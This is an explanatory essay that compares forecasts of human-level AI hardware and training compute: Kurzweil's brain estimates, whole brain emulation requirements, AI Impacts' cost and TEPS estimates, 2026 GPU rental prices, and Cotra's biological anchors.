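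Fifteen regions is a small part of the several hundred Kurzweil believed the brain has, and hearing is one of the easier functions to test against a model. To show that the rest was manageable, he argued that the genome, with its redundancies removed, holds only about 12 million bytes of information about the brain. But genes direct how a brain grows, and experience supplies much of what ends up in it. As Kurzweil himself writes in his chapter on 2019, the genetic code does not specify the exact wiring, and connections form and compete as the brain develops. A short genome suggests that the brain's design may be simple, but an adult's abilities also depend on what the brain has learned, which the genome's length does not measure.

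Developers built today's leading AI systems by training artificial neural networks on text and other data. These networks borrow a general idea from biology, but developers did not copy them from brain scans. Kurzweil has so far been wrong about where capable software would come from. He expected that by 2029 researchers would have decoded many of the brain's regions, though fewer than half, and that much of the computing in machines would run on networks derived from those regions.

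However, he had described another route in the prologue to the 1999 book, where he suggests that engineers could train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. Computers would be able to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. This is close to how developers train language models. Kurzweil gave it much less space than reverse engineering and offered no trend for calculating its date, so it was more a good guess about the method than a forecast like his price curves.

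Kurzweil now credits new algorithms and very large data sets with breakthroughs that came sooner than even experts expected. He still predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test in 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it by text will be unable to tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. A pass by 2029 would vindicate the date he published in 1999, but it would not be evidence for reverse engineering the brain, since the machine would almost certainly have learned from data.

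Software trained on data also makes Kurzweil's hardware dates a poor guide to what machines can do. At his 2 × 10^16 calculations per second per brain, the computing capacity behind Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers equals only about 5,000 brains. GPT-5 therefore needed far less computing capacity for the tasks it could do than Kurzweil's brain figure implies.

Kurzweil's prices, like Moravec's, leave out the cost of training. He said that a machine with human-level abilities would need an education, as a child does, but could complete twenty years of it in a few weeks or days and then pass the results to other machines. Completing it in three weeks would mean learning at about 350 times human speed. If the machine has to do as much computing as a brain does in twenty years, this would take about 350 brains' worth of hardware for three weeks. The $1,000 computer could run the educated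 mind afterwards, but on its own it would need twenty years to do the educating.

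## Whole brain emulation: when the software is a scanned brain

In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan one person's brain and model every component and connection, and the model should behave much as the original did. They would not need to learn how each region works, whereas Kurzweil wanted engineers to scan brains to learn this and then build something better. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford, estimates that emulating a human brain would take 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, and up to 10^43 if the model has to follow every molecule. The range is wide because it covers several programs, which model the brain in increasing detail.

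### What a scan supplies

A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

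The scan records the state of one brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly. To run, the model also needs update rules, which specify how each component changes from one moment to the next. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay that draws on the 2025 report, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network and points out that even a perfect scan is useless without the rules.

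Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a brain can be emulated from a scan and the local rules its parts follow. A correct model of the parts would reproduce the behaviour of the whole, so nobody would have to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is. This requires what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail the finer processes stop mattering to the larger ones. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain does too.

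### Computing demand at each level of detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. For each level from 3 to 10, it multiplies the number of items in the model by the operations needed to update one item and the updates per second.

| Level | What the model adds | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
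| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual spikes | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 (but the product is 10^19) |
| 5 | Voltages and ion currents within each neuron | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 9 | Proteins, their states and their places in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
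| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Level 4 is the easiest to work by hand. A brain of 10^11 neurons with 10,000 connections each has 10^15 connections. If the program updates every connection once a millisecond and each update takes 10 operations, it needs

10^15 connections × 10 operations × 1,000 updates per second = 10^19 FLOP/s

The roadmap gives 10^18, which appears to be a mistake. Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, short segments that each have their own voltage, and updates them ten times as often. The roadmap's total of 10^22 is based on 1,000 operations per update, but its table lists this figure as operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21.

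Between levels 3 and 9, the number of items grows by a factor of 10^8, the operations per update by 10^3 and the updates per second by 10^4. Multiplied together, these account for the whole 10^15-fold range.

Like Kurzweil's figure, the level-4 total includes constant updates to synapses that are silent most of the time. Event-driven software avoids this by computing a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, although tracking all the spikes could cancel the gain in dense, highly active networks.

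In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Levels 4 to 6 alone span a millionfold difference in computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million of hardware would be enough for level 4 in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. For level 6, the dates were 2044 and 2087. At the price of the chip that Carlsmith listed in 2020, $1 million bought 10^16 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of what the supercomputer trend implied for that year and more than ten times what the ordinary-computer trend implied.

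### A brain-equivalent that changes with the program

For Moravec and Kurzweil, B was an estimate of what a brain can do. In an emulation forecast, a brain-equivalent is the hardware needed to run a particular program at human speed, so the unit is the program's runtime compute, R. This unit changes with the emulation's level of detail. Computers that together perform 10^22 FLOP/s can run 1,000 emulations at level 4, one at level 5, or a thousandth of one at level 6.

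The same stock holds ten million brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this speed is enough for a computer to do a brain's tasks, given the right software. By that measure, a level-5 emulation has a software efficiency, s, of one ten-millionth. Emulation would be an extremely wasteful way to do mental work, but programmers would not have to find a better one.

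More computing can therefore make up for less understanding of the brain. A model at level 4 needs far less hardware than one at level 6, but its builders must know how to summarise the chemistry of a synapse in a few numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to be more detailed than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. As they learned, R would fall and the same machines could run more emulations.

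These counts also assume that the chosen level is enough to produce a working mind. The roadmap has a separate scale of success that starts with a list of the brain's parts and goes on to an emulation that behaves like one particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom define a further step, an emulation that can do a normal human job, but don't examine it, though it is the one that matters for a count of digital workers.

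### Computing, memory and data as of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation and memory needed to run simplified brain models of several species. In their mouse model, each neuron needs 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For the mouse's 70 million neurons, the total is around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs four to seven chips to fit in memory.

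For a human brain, they expect a biophysically detailed model to need an exascale computer, one that performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s, to run in real time. The neurons in their more complex scenario have five compartments each. If each compartment takes about 1,000 operations per millisecond, 86 billion neurons need

86 billion neurons × 5 compartments × 1,000,000 FLOP/s = 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

before counting the synapses. This is the same kind of model as the roadmap's level 5, which comes to 10^22. Most of the difference is due to the number of compartments, five per neuron instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model could need hundreds. The unit can therefore change by a factor of more than 10,000 even when two authors agree on the level.

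The lower figure also leaves out long-term changes in the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues say that emulations without these changes could not form new memories. Such an emulation of an accountant might still know the tax rules but couldn't remember a new client.

Memory is a harder limit than arithmetic at human scale too. At the mouse's 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. Zanichelli and colleagues expect to need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI built with 100,000 of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips. Colossus has a peak capacity of over 10^20 FLOP/s, or over a hundred brain-equivalents at 10^18 FLOP/s each, yet it might have room for only a few emulations. The imbalance has been growing. Every two years over the past two decades, peak computing speed has tripled, while the speed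 of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold.

The scan would take up far more storage than the running model. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much. Software would then have to trace every neuron through the images, and people would have to correct its mistakes.

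### What researchers have emulated so far

Nobody had produced a faithful emulation of any animal by September 2025, when the report came out. BAAIWorm, one of the most complete models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in a simulated body and reproduces its zigzag movement. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's whole brain, and models built on the map have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

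The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A similar volume of human cortex contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them. These maps also lack most of the molecular information that determines how a synapse behaves, and no one can yet reliably infer a neuron's activity from its structure. Researchers can fill this gap in small animals by recording the activity of their neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues see no prospect of recording every neuron in a living human brain. So even a complete scan of a human brain would supply only part of the software.

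Human-scale brain simulations already exist without a synapse-level scan. Lu and colleagues, whose work the report describes, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, at between 1/65 and 1/119 of real-time speed. They set the connections using brain images that show how strongly regions are linked but cannot show individual synapses. By neuron count and speed, their cluster supplied about 1% of a brain-equivalent at that level of detail. None of that capacity counted as emulation of a person, because the network did not reproduce any individual's wiring.

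Making the software would be expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Automation is lowering the cost of mapping. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $86 billion. Like the cost of training, the cost of mapping is a one-off expense, and each further copy requires only another machine.

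### When software arrives after the hardware

The low cost of copying the software matters most if the software arrives later than the hardware. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines the claim by Moravec and others that human-level software will follow within about two decades of cheap human-level hardware. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, explains what follows if software develops more slowly than hardware.

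If hardware is the bottleneck, the software is ready before any machine is big enough to run it. The first human-level system then appears as soon as the best-funded project can afford one, with little capacity left for more copies until hardware gets cheaper. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep improving for years after they pass the required capacity, so once the software works, its owners can run a great many copies, or faster ones. This surplus is a hardware overhang, like the one after a large training run. But a scanned brain has already done its learning, so its overhang comes mainly from hardware improving while the software was unfinished.

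A level-4 emulation, for example, needs 10^19 FLOP/s, which would have cost $1 billion at Carlsmith's 2020 price of $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s. A project with that much to spend on chips could have run one emulation in 2020 if the scan and the update rules had been ready. Spread over five years, the hardware for this single worker would have cost $200 million a year.

If the software arrives in 2040 instead, the same $1 billion would pay for about 1,300 copies on the slower of the roadmap's two main price trends, in which computing becomes ten times cheaper every 6.4 years. Each copy would cost roughly $150,000 a year. On the faster trend, computing becomes ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, and the $1 billion would pay for about 250,000 copies at less than $1,000 a year each. Both estimates ignore inflation and electricity costs, and assume that the chips deliver their full capacity and have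 enough memory.

Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition.

That conclusion assumes that R is the same whenever the software arrives. The roadmap gives a reason to doubt this, since extra hardware lets researchers work with less understanding. With a million times more computing, they could try a level-6 model that copies chemistry they don't know how to simplify. The first emulation would then come sooner and use most of the hardware expected to be left over. An overhang builds only if what's missing is something that more computing cannot replace, such as the scan.

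The argument also assumes that many copies can get much more done than one. Sandberg's own case for a software bottleneck weakens this assumption. He notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold without a matching gain in machine intelligence, and he suggests that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do better than 1,000 working for ten. If research depends that much on slow sequences of ideas and experiments, 250,000 emulated researchers would speed it up less than one might expect from their number. Running fewer copies at higher speed would help more with the thinking, but experiments in the physical world would still take as long.

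A start limited by hardware might not stay gradual either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the possibility that AI systems improve their own software so quickly that a chip shortage hardly slows progress.

Sandberg hoped in 2010 that faster work on scanning and neuroscience could bring emulation early, while hardware was still the limit. He warned that if the neuroscience stalled, emulation would build up its own overhang. This seems to have happened at modest levels of detail. Colossus can do enough arithmetic for ten level-4 emulations, though it may not have enough memory, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. At the roadmap's level 5, however, Colossus has only a hundredth of the capacity needed for one emulation, so hardware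 is also still a limit.

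## AI Impacts: hardware that costs no more than a brain

AI Impacts defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain, at no greater cost than running a brain. A supercomputer that matches a brain but costs $10,000 an hour is too expensive to count. The cost limit accounts for whether people could do the same work for less, which a company would want to know even if it could afford the chips for ten emulations.

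### Why hardware and software have separate definitions

AI Impacts defines human-level software as software that can produce any human behaviour while using hardware as efficiently as the brain does. If both the hardware and the software are human-level, a machine can do the same work as a person for the same price.

To see how the two combine, let p be the price of one FLOP/s for one hour. An hour of human-level work then costs

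p × B / s

The hardware date is when p × B falls to the hourly cost of a person, for which AI Impacts uses a wage of about $100. If the software has an s of 0.01 on that date, an hour of work still costs $10,000. If s is 100, an hour of work costs $1, and AI would already have matched the cost of a person when a brain's worth of hardware cost $10,000 an hour. So the hardware date is also the date when AI matches the cost of a person only if software reaches an s of 1 at about the same time.

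AI Impacts treats hardware and software separately because it does not know how much each contributes to AI progress. On the project's blog, Katja Grace (2015) describes two extremes. The brain may use simple methods that somebody will find soon after the hardware is affordable, or it may use methods so good that no realistic amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. Because the first is possible, she thinks human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when human-level hardware does. Her argument also implies that if the hardware arrives and human-level AI does not follow, hardware cannot be almost all that matters. Applying this test requires knowing what a brain's worth of hardware costs.

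### From $3 to $700 billion an hour

In April 2015 Grace worked out an hourly price from Moravec's 100 million MIPS. She converted instructions to floating-point operations with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, where MFLOPS means millions of FLOP/s. This gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The cheapest hardware AI Impacts could find cost $3 for a billion FLOP/s. Spread over three years, that is about $10^-13 per FLOP/s for each hour, so the brain costs

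3 × 10^13 FLOP/s × $10^-13 = $3 an hour

A person who earned $100 an hour cost about 30 times as much as the hardware. Grace assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every four years, so the hardware would have matched that wage in about 2009. If Moravec was right, and hardware mattered far more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

Moravec expected affordable brain-equivalents only in the 2020s, because he was waiting for a $1,000 machine. Grace thought buyers would pay about $1 million for a computer that lasted three years and replaced a worker on $50 an hour. A $1,000 machine would cost 16 cents an hour over three years, even if it worked only 40 hours a week. Her price is a thousand times his, which makes the date just over ten years earlier.

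She then priced other brain figures in the same way.

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Origin | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | Moravec | $3 | 2009 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| 10^18 | Emulation, level 4 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| 10^22 | Emulation, level 5 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| 10^25 | Emulation, level 6 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

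AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a range from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. It covers nearly the same brain figures, and its prices are lower mainly because it assumes the hardware lasts five years instead of three. The whole range comes from disagreement about B, since every entry uses the same price for computing. The choice of wage matters much less, since comparing the machine with a person earning $10 an hour would delay each date in the table by only four years.

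Long-term storage adds almost nothing to these prices. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes, allowing about one byte per synapse. At $30 a terabyte, that much storage cost $300 to $3,000 in 2015, or at most 7 cents an hour over five years, according to AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015). But a program that runs at human speed needs its data in much faster memory, which costs far more.

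### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts measured how fast the brain moves information, to try to avoid the dispute over how many operations each spike requires. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer benchmark. In the benchmark, a computer builds a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and searches outwards from one point to the rest. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

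A brain cannot take this test, but it is also a network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counts one traversal whenever a spike reaches a synapse:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Carlsmith's count of spike arrivals starts from almost the same product. The advantage of TEPS is that the result can be compared directly with a computer's measured score, without guessing how many FLOP each spike requires.

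Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had the highest score in 2014, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this measure, the brain was roughly 1 to 30 times as powerful as Sequoia.

AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* also uses Sequoia to estimate the price. Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,700 an hour over five years, plus $400 an hour for electricity. Dividing the total hourly cost by Sequoia's score gives $0.26 an hour for a billion TEPS. At that price, a brain's worth of communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. Grace's (2015) *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* forecasts that if the price falls tenfold every four years, it will reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029.

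The $0.26 figure depends heavily on one supercomputer, Sequoia. Among the five supercomputers for which AI Impacts found prices, a billion TEPS cost between $0.09 and $4.75 an hour, partly because some had used only a fraction of their processors in the test. AI Impacts chose Sequoia because it had used all of its processors and the laboratory had confirmed the price. An iPad 3 delivered TEPS at the same price. The rate of decline is less certain because the benchmark was too new to show a trend. AI Impacts instead used the trend in the price of FLOP/s, after finding that the leading supercomputers scored 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s.

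The estimate of the brain's TEPS includes only signals between neurons, so it is too low if important communication happens inside them. It also assumes that following one edge is equivalent to one spike. The exact timing of a spike might carry extra information, although one of the project's researchers expected this to change the answer by less than a factor of two. Finally, the estimate applies the average firing rate of neurons to synapses, which would be wrong if the neurons that fire most often had unusually many or few connections.

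Points in the benchmark's networks also have fewer connections than neurons do, averaging 32 compared with 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, because search time depends mostly on the total number of connections. Many of the brain's connections are also local, which should make them easier for a computer to follow than random ones.

The most important assumption is that communication limits both brains and the computers that would replace them. As evidence, AI Impacts cites the energy and tissue the brain devotes to sending signals. It estimates that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, which is a substantial share but does not show that communication is the main limit. If each spike also sets off a lot of computing inside the receiving neuron, a machine with enough TEPS could still be far too slow. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a lower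 bound on the communication needed to simulate neurons and their firing.

Supercomputers have since moved well into the brain's estimated range of 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. 3L3C's *AI Cloud Graph Speed*, a post on a marketing blog, cites a record of 410 trillion. Small machines have improved too. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), an official ranking by energy efficiency, lists a computer that reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of them would match the low estimate for a brain. But that computer searched a network of only 67 million points, while a brain has about 100 billion neurons. Ten such computers could not hold the brain's network, and a large enough cluster would have to pass signals between machines, which is the expensive part.

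### The probabilities published in 2017

In December 2017 AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. It calculated the waiting time T, in years, as

T = log(H / C) / log(R)

H is how much computing a dollar must buy for hardware to be human-level, C is how much a dollar bought in 2017, and R is the factor by which the amount it buys grows each year.

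To estimate H, AI Impacts converted its TEPS estimate into 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, using the ratio between supercomputers' scores on the two measures. Paying someone $100 an hour around the clock for three years costs about $2.6 million, so hardware is human-level when $2.6 million buys that many FLOP/s. This makes H 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. C was 0.3 to 30 × 10^9. R was 1.16 to 1.78 because prices had fallen tenfold every 10 to 16 years recently, but every four years over the longer term.

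With the slowest growth, T ranges from −14 to 41 years, which puts the arrival of human-level hardware between about 2003 and 2058. With the fastest growth, the same values of H and C narrow the range to about 2014 to 2028. AI Impacts then replaced the endpoints with probability distributions and got a T of −14 to 22 years. A much wider set of brain figures gave −31 to 99 years. It weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider one at 40% to reach its published probabilities, and said it was not confident in them.

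The weights are a judgement, and the calculation also loses much of what TEPS was supposed to add. AI Impacts had measured communication because arithmetic might be the cheaper part of a brain-sized computer. Here it converted the result to FLOP/s and used the price of arithmetic on graphics chips, $0.03 to $3 per billion FLOP/s. Applying the same conversion to Sequoia's price for TEPS gives about $20 per billion FLOP/s. If communication is the bottleneck, the 30% was probably too high.

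### The project's own warnings

The 2015 price of $3 an hour may be much too high. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) acknowledges that later records show much lower prices for the same period and that the conflict is unresolved. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, later revised) puts the 2015 figure at 10 to 100 times its estimate for 2017, a larger gap than two years of progress could explain. If the later records are right, hardware equivalent to a brain by Moravec's estimate may have cost between 3 and 30 cents an hour in 2015, and every other price in Grace's table would fall by the same factor.

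*Global computing capacity* is the only AI Impacts estimate discussed here that is explicitly labeled "out of date", and AI Impacts adds that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015, the year it describes. It puts the combined capacity of the world's computers at the end of that year at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This was equivalent to 200 to 1,500 brains if a brain is taken as 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates AI Impacts knew of, or up to 50 million if it is taken as 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Both counts assume software as efficient as the brain.

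AI Impacts reached the total by estimating that people spent $300 billion to $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015, dividing by $3 per billion FLOP/s and assuming that machines last three years. An earlier estimate by Vipul Naik was far higher, at 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. AI Impacts rejected it because even the lower end would cost $10 trillion a year to maintain, more than a tenth of the world's economic output. But that objection relies on the doubtful price of $3 per billion FLOP/s. At a tenth of that price, Naik's lower figure would cost $1 trillion a year, which is within AI Impacts' own range for actual spending.

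The project's total also implied that world capacity had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, after growing by more than 60% a year for two decades. AI Impacts found this slowdown surprising. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title, *Global computing capacity*, still repeats the old total and the warning. It also suggests that computers will overtake all human brains combined sometime between now and the end of the 22nd century.

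AI Impacts directs readers to its newer estimate, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which covers graphics chips (GPUs) and Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) but not ordinary processors. The project uses yearly sales, computing per dollar and an average GPU life of six years to estimate a total of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. That is 4,000 brain-equivalents at 10^18 FLOP/s each, or about 130 million at 3 × 10^13. In December 2024 AI Impacts added that these were probably peak rates, so both counts still need to be multiplied by u, which reduces them to 1,200 and 40 million if u is 0.3.

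### The price of a brain-hour in 2026

From 1 October 2026 the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Moravec's brain, at 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, takes up 3% of the chip:

0.03 × $4.50 = about 14 cents an hour

If the chip does useful work only 30% of the time, the price is 45 cents. Using another seller's rate would not change the result much. Alpha One Index's *AI Infrastructure Index* lists H100 rates from $1.87 to $6.15 in March 2026, which give 6 to 18 cents at peak.

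Grace's $3 has therefore become 14 cents. A tenfold fall every four years would have brought it to less than half a cent. However, the $3 and the 14 cents are hard to compare, because her figure covers only the purchase of hardware, while a rental price also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. In 2015 Amazon charged $0.012 an hour for a billion FLOP/s, so renting Moravec's brain would have cost about $360 an hour. The fall from $360 to 14 cents is more than 2,000-fold.

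Much of this fall comes from the change in number format. The benchmarks behind the 2015 prices generally use 64-bit arithmetic, which the H100 runs at 26 trillion FLOP/s or more, according to The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*. At that speed, matching Moravec's estimate of the brain takes slightly more than one chip and costs up to $5.20 an hour, more than Grace's original $3. The 14-cent figure is the better one to use for AI software, which can use 16-bit numbers, but it doesn't show that the same arithmetic has become 20 times cheaper.

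AI Impacts based its probabilities on brain figures of 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At the H100's 16-bit peak, a brain-hour would then cost $45 to about $1,500. That range still includes the $100 wage, so nobody can say with confidence whether human-level hardware has arrived, and Grace's test of how much hardware matters remains inconclusive.

Rents rose during 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites data showing that the price of an hour on an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. Rents for the newer H200 have risen 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The formula for T assumes that computing gets cheaper every year, but when demand for chips exceeds supply, the price of a brain-hour can rise even on the same hardware.

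## Cotra and Davidson: adding the cost and the progress of software

AI Impacts estimated the hourly cost of running hardware with the computing capacity of a human brain, but that hardware also needs a useful program, which someone has to develop. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a program and when a developer could afford it. Her colleague Tom Davidson extended the forecast in 2023 by accounting for how AI systems could speed up the research that improves chips and software.

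Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defines that much change as a tenfold increase in economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### From a brain figure to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She assumes that a model built with 2020 methods would use computation less efficiently than the brain, and so would need about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (the amount of thinking a person does in one second). R is therefore 10^16 FLOP/s and s is 0.1.

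Cotra then estimates the model's size, measured by its number of parameters, or weights. A typical neural network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass. She expects 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough for human speed, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second per parameter. She settles on roughly 30, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, within the usual range for the number of synapses in the brain.

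Larger networks need more training data. Cotra estimates that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. She is much less sure how long each example has to be, a quantity she calls the effective horizon length. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A trainer can check a guess at the next word almost immediately, but may have to wait a year to learn whether a research plan was good.

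The size of the training run follows from these numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her median for the number of examples as 22 trillion. If each one lasts 32 seconds, the run needs

10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 = 7 × 10^30 FLOP

This is close to 10^31, Cotra's median for short horizons. Her medians do not match such products exactly because she combined probability distributions instead of single values.

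The brain figure affects this result twice, because a model that does more computing per second also has more parameters and needs more training examples. A brain figure ten times higher makes the training run about 63 times larger. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s changes a hardware-only count by a factor of 10,000, but Cotra's training run by a factor of about 16 million. Later experiments found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would raise that factor to 100 million.

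By Cotra's optimistic estimate, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP of training in 2020. A run of 10^31 FLOP would then have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's economic output that year. The hardware to run one copy of the finished model would have cost only $1 million at the price of the chip Carlsmith listed.

### The six anchors

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. Three of them use the formula above with different horizon lengths.

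| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes a multiple of the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples last 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and examples last 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
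| Neural network, long horizon | Examples last 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor is close to Kurzweil's idea of educating a machine as one educates a child. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. This is only about ten times the computation that DeepMind used, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra thought that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She also noted that AI systems learn far more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She therefore multiplied the anchor by 1,000,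 then raised the median to 10^28 by ruling out amounts that companies could easily have afforded.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, they would have performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. She called this estimate rough and gave it much less weight than the neural-network anchors. She also allowed a 10% chance that even this much computation would not be enough.

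The genome anchor relies on the fact that evolution searched through short genomes that build large brains, not through the brains themselves. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact model. Training a small model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost $2 million to $3 million if the genome anchor were right, but about $200 million with an ordinary network. Nobody had done it, which suggested to her that the cheaper method did not work.

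The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that could replace almost any worker would have to learn new skills on the job as quickly as people do. Evolution selected animals for that ability over whole lifetimes, so training might need examples that last months or years. But shorter examples might be enough, because people can reward a good decision long before its consequences are known, and a model trained on short tasks may be able to handle long ones. Her example is OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which learned to win games of about 20 minutes from training with a horizon of about two minutes.

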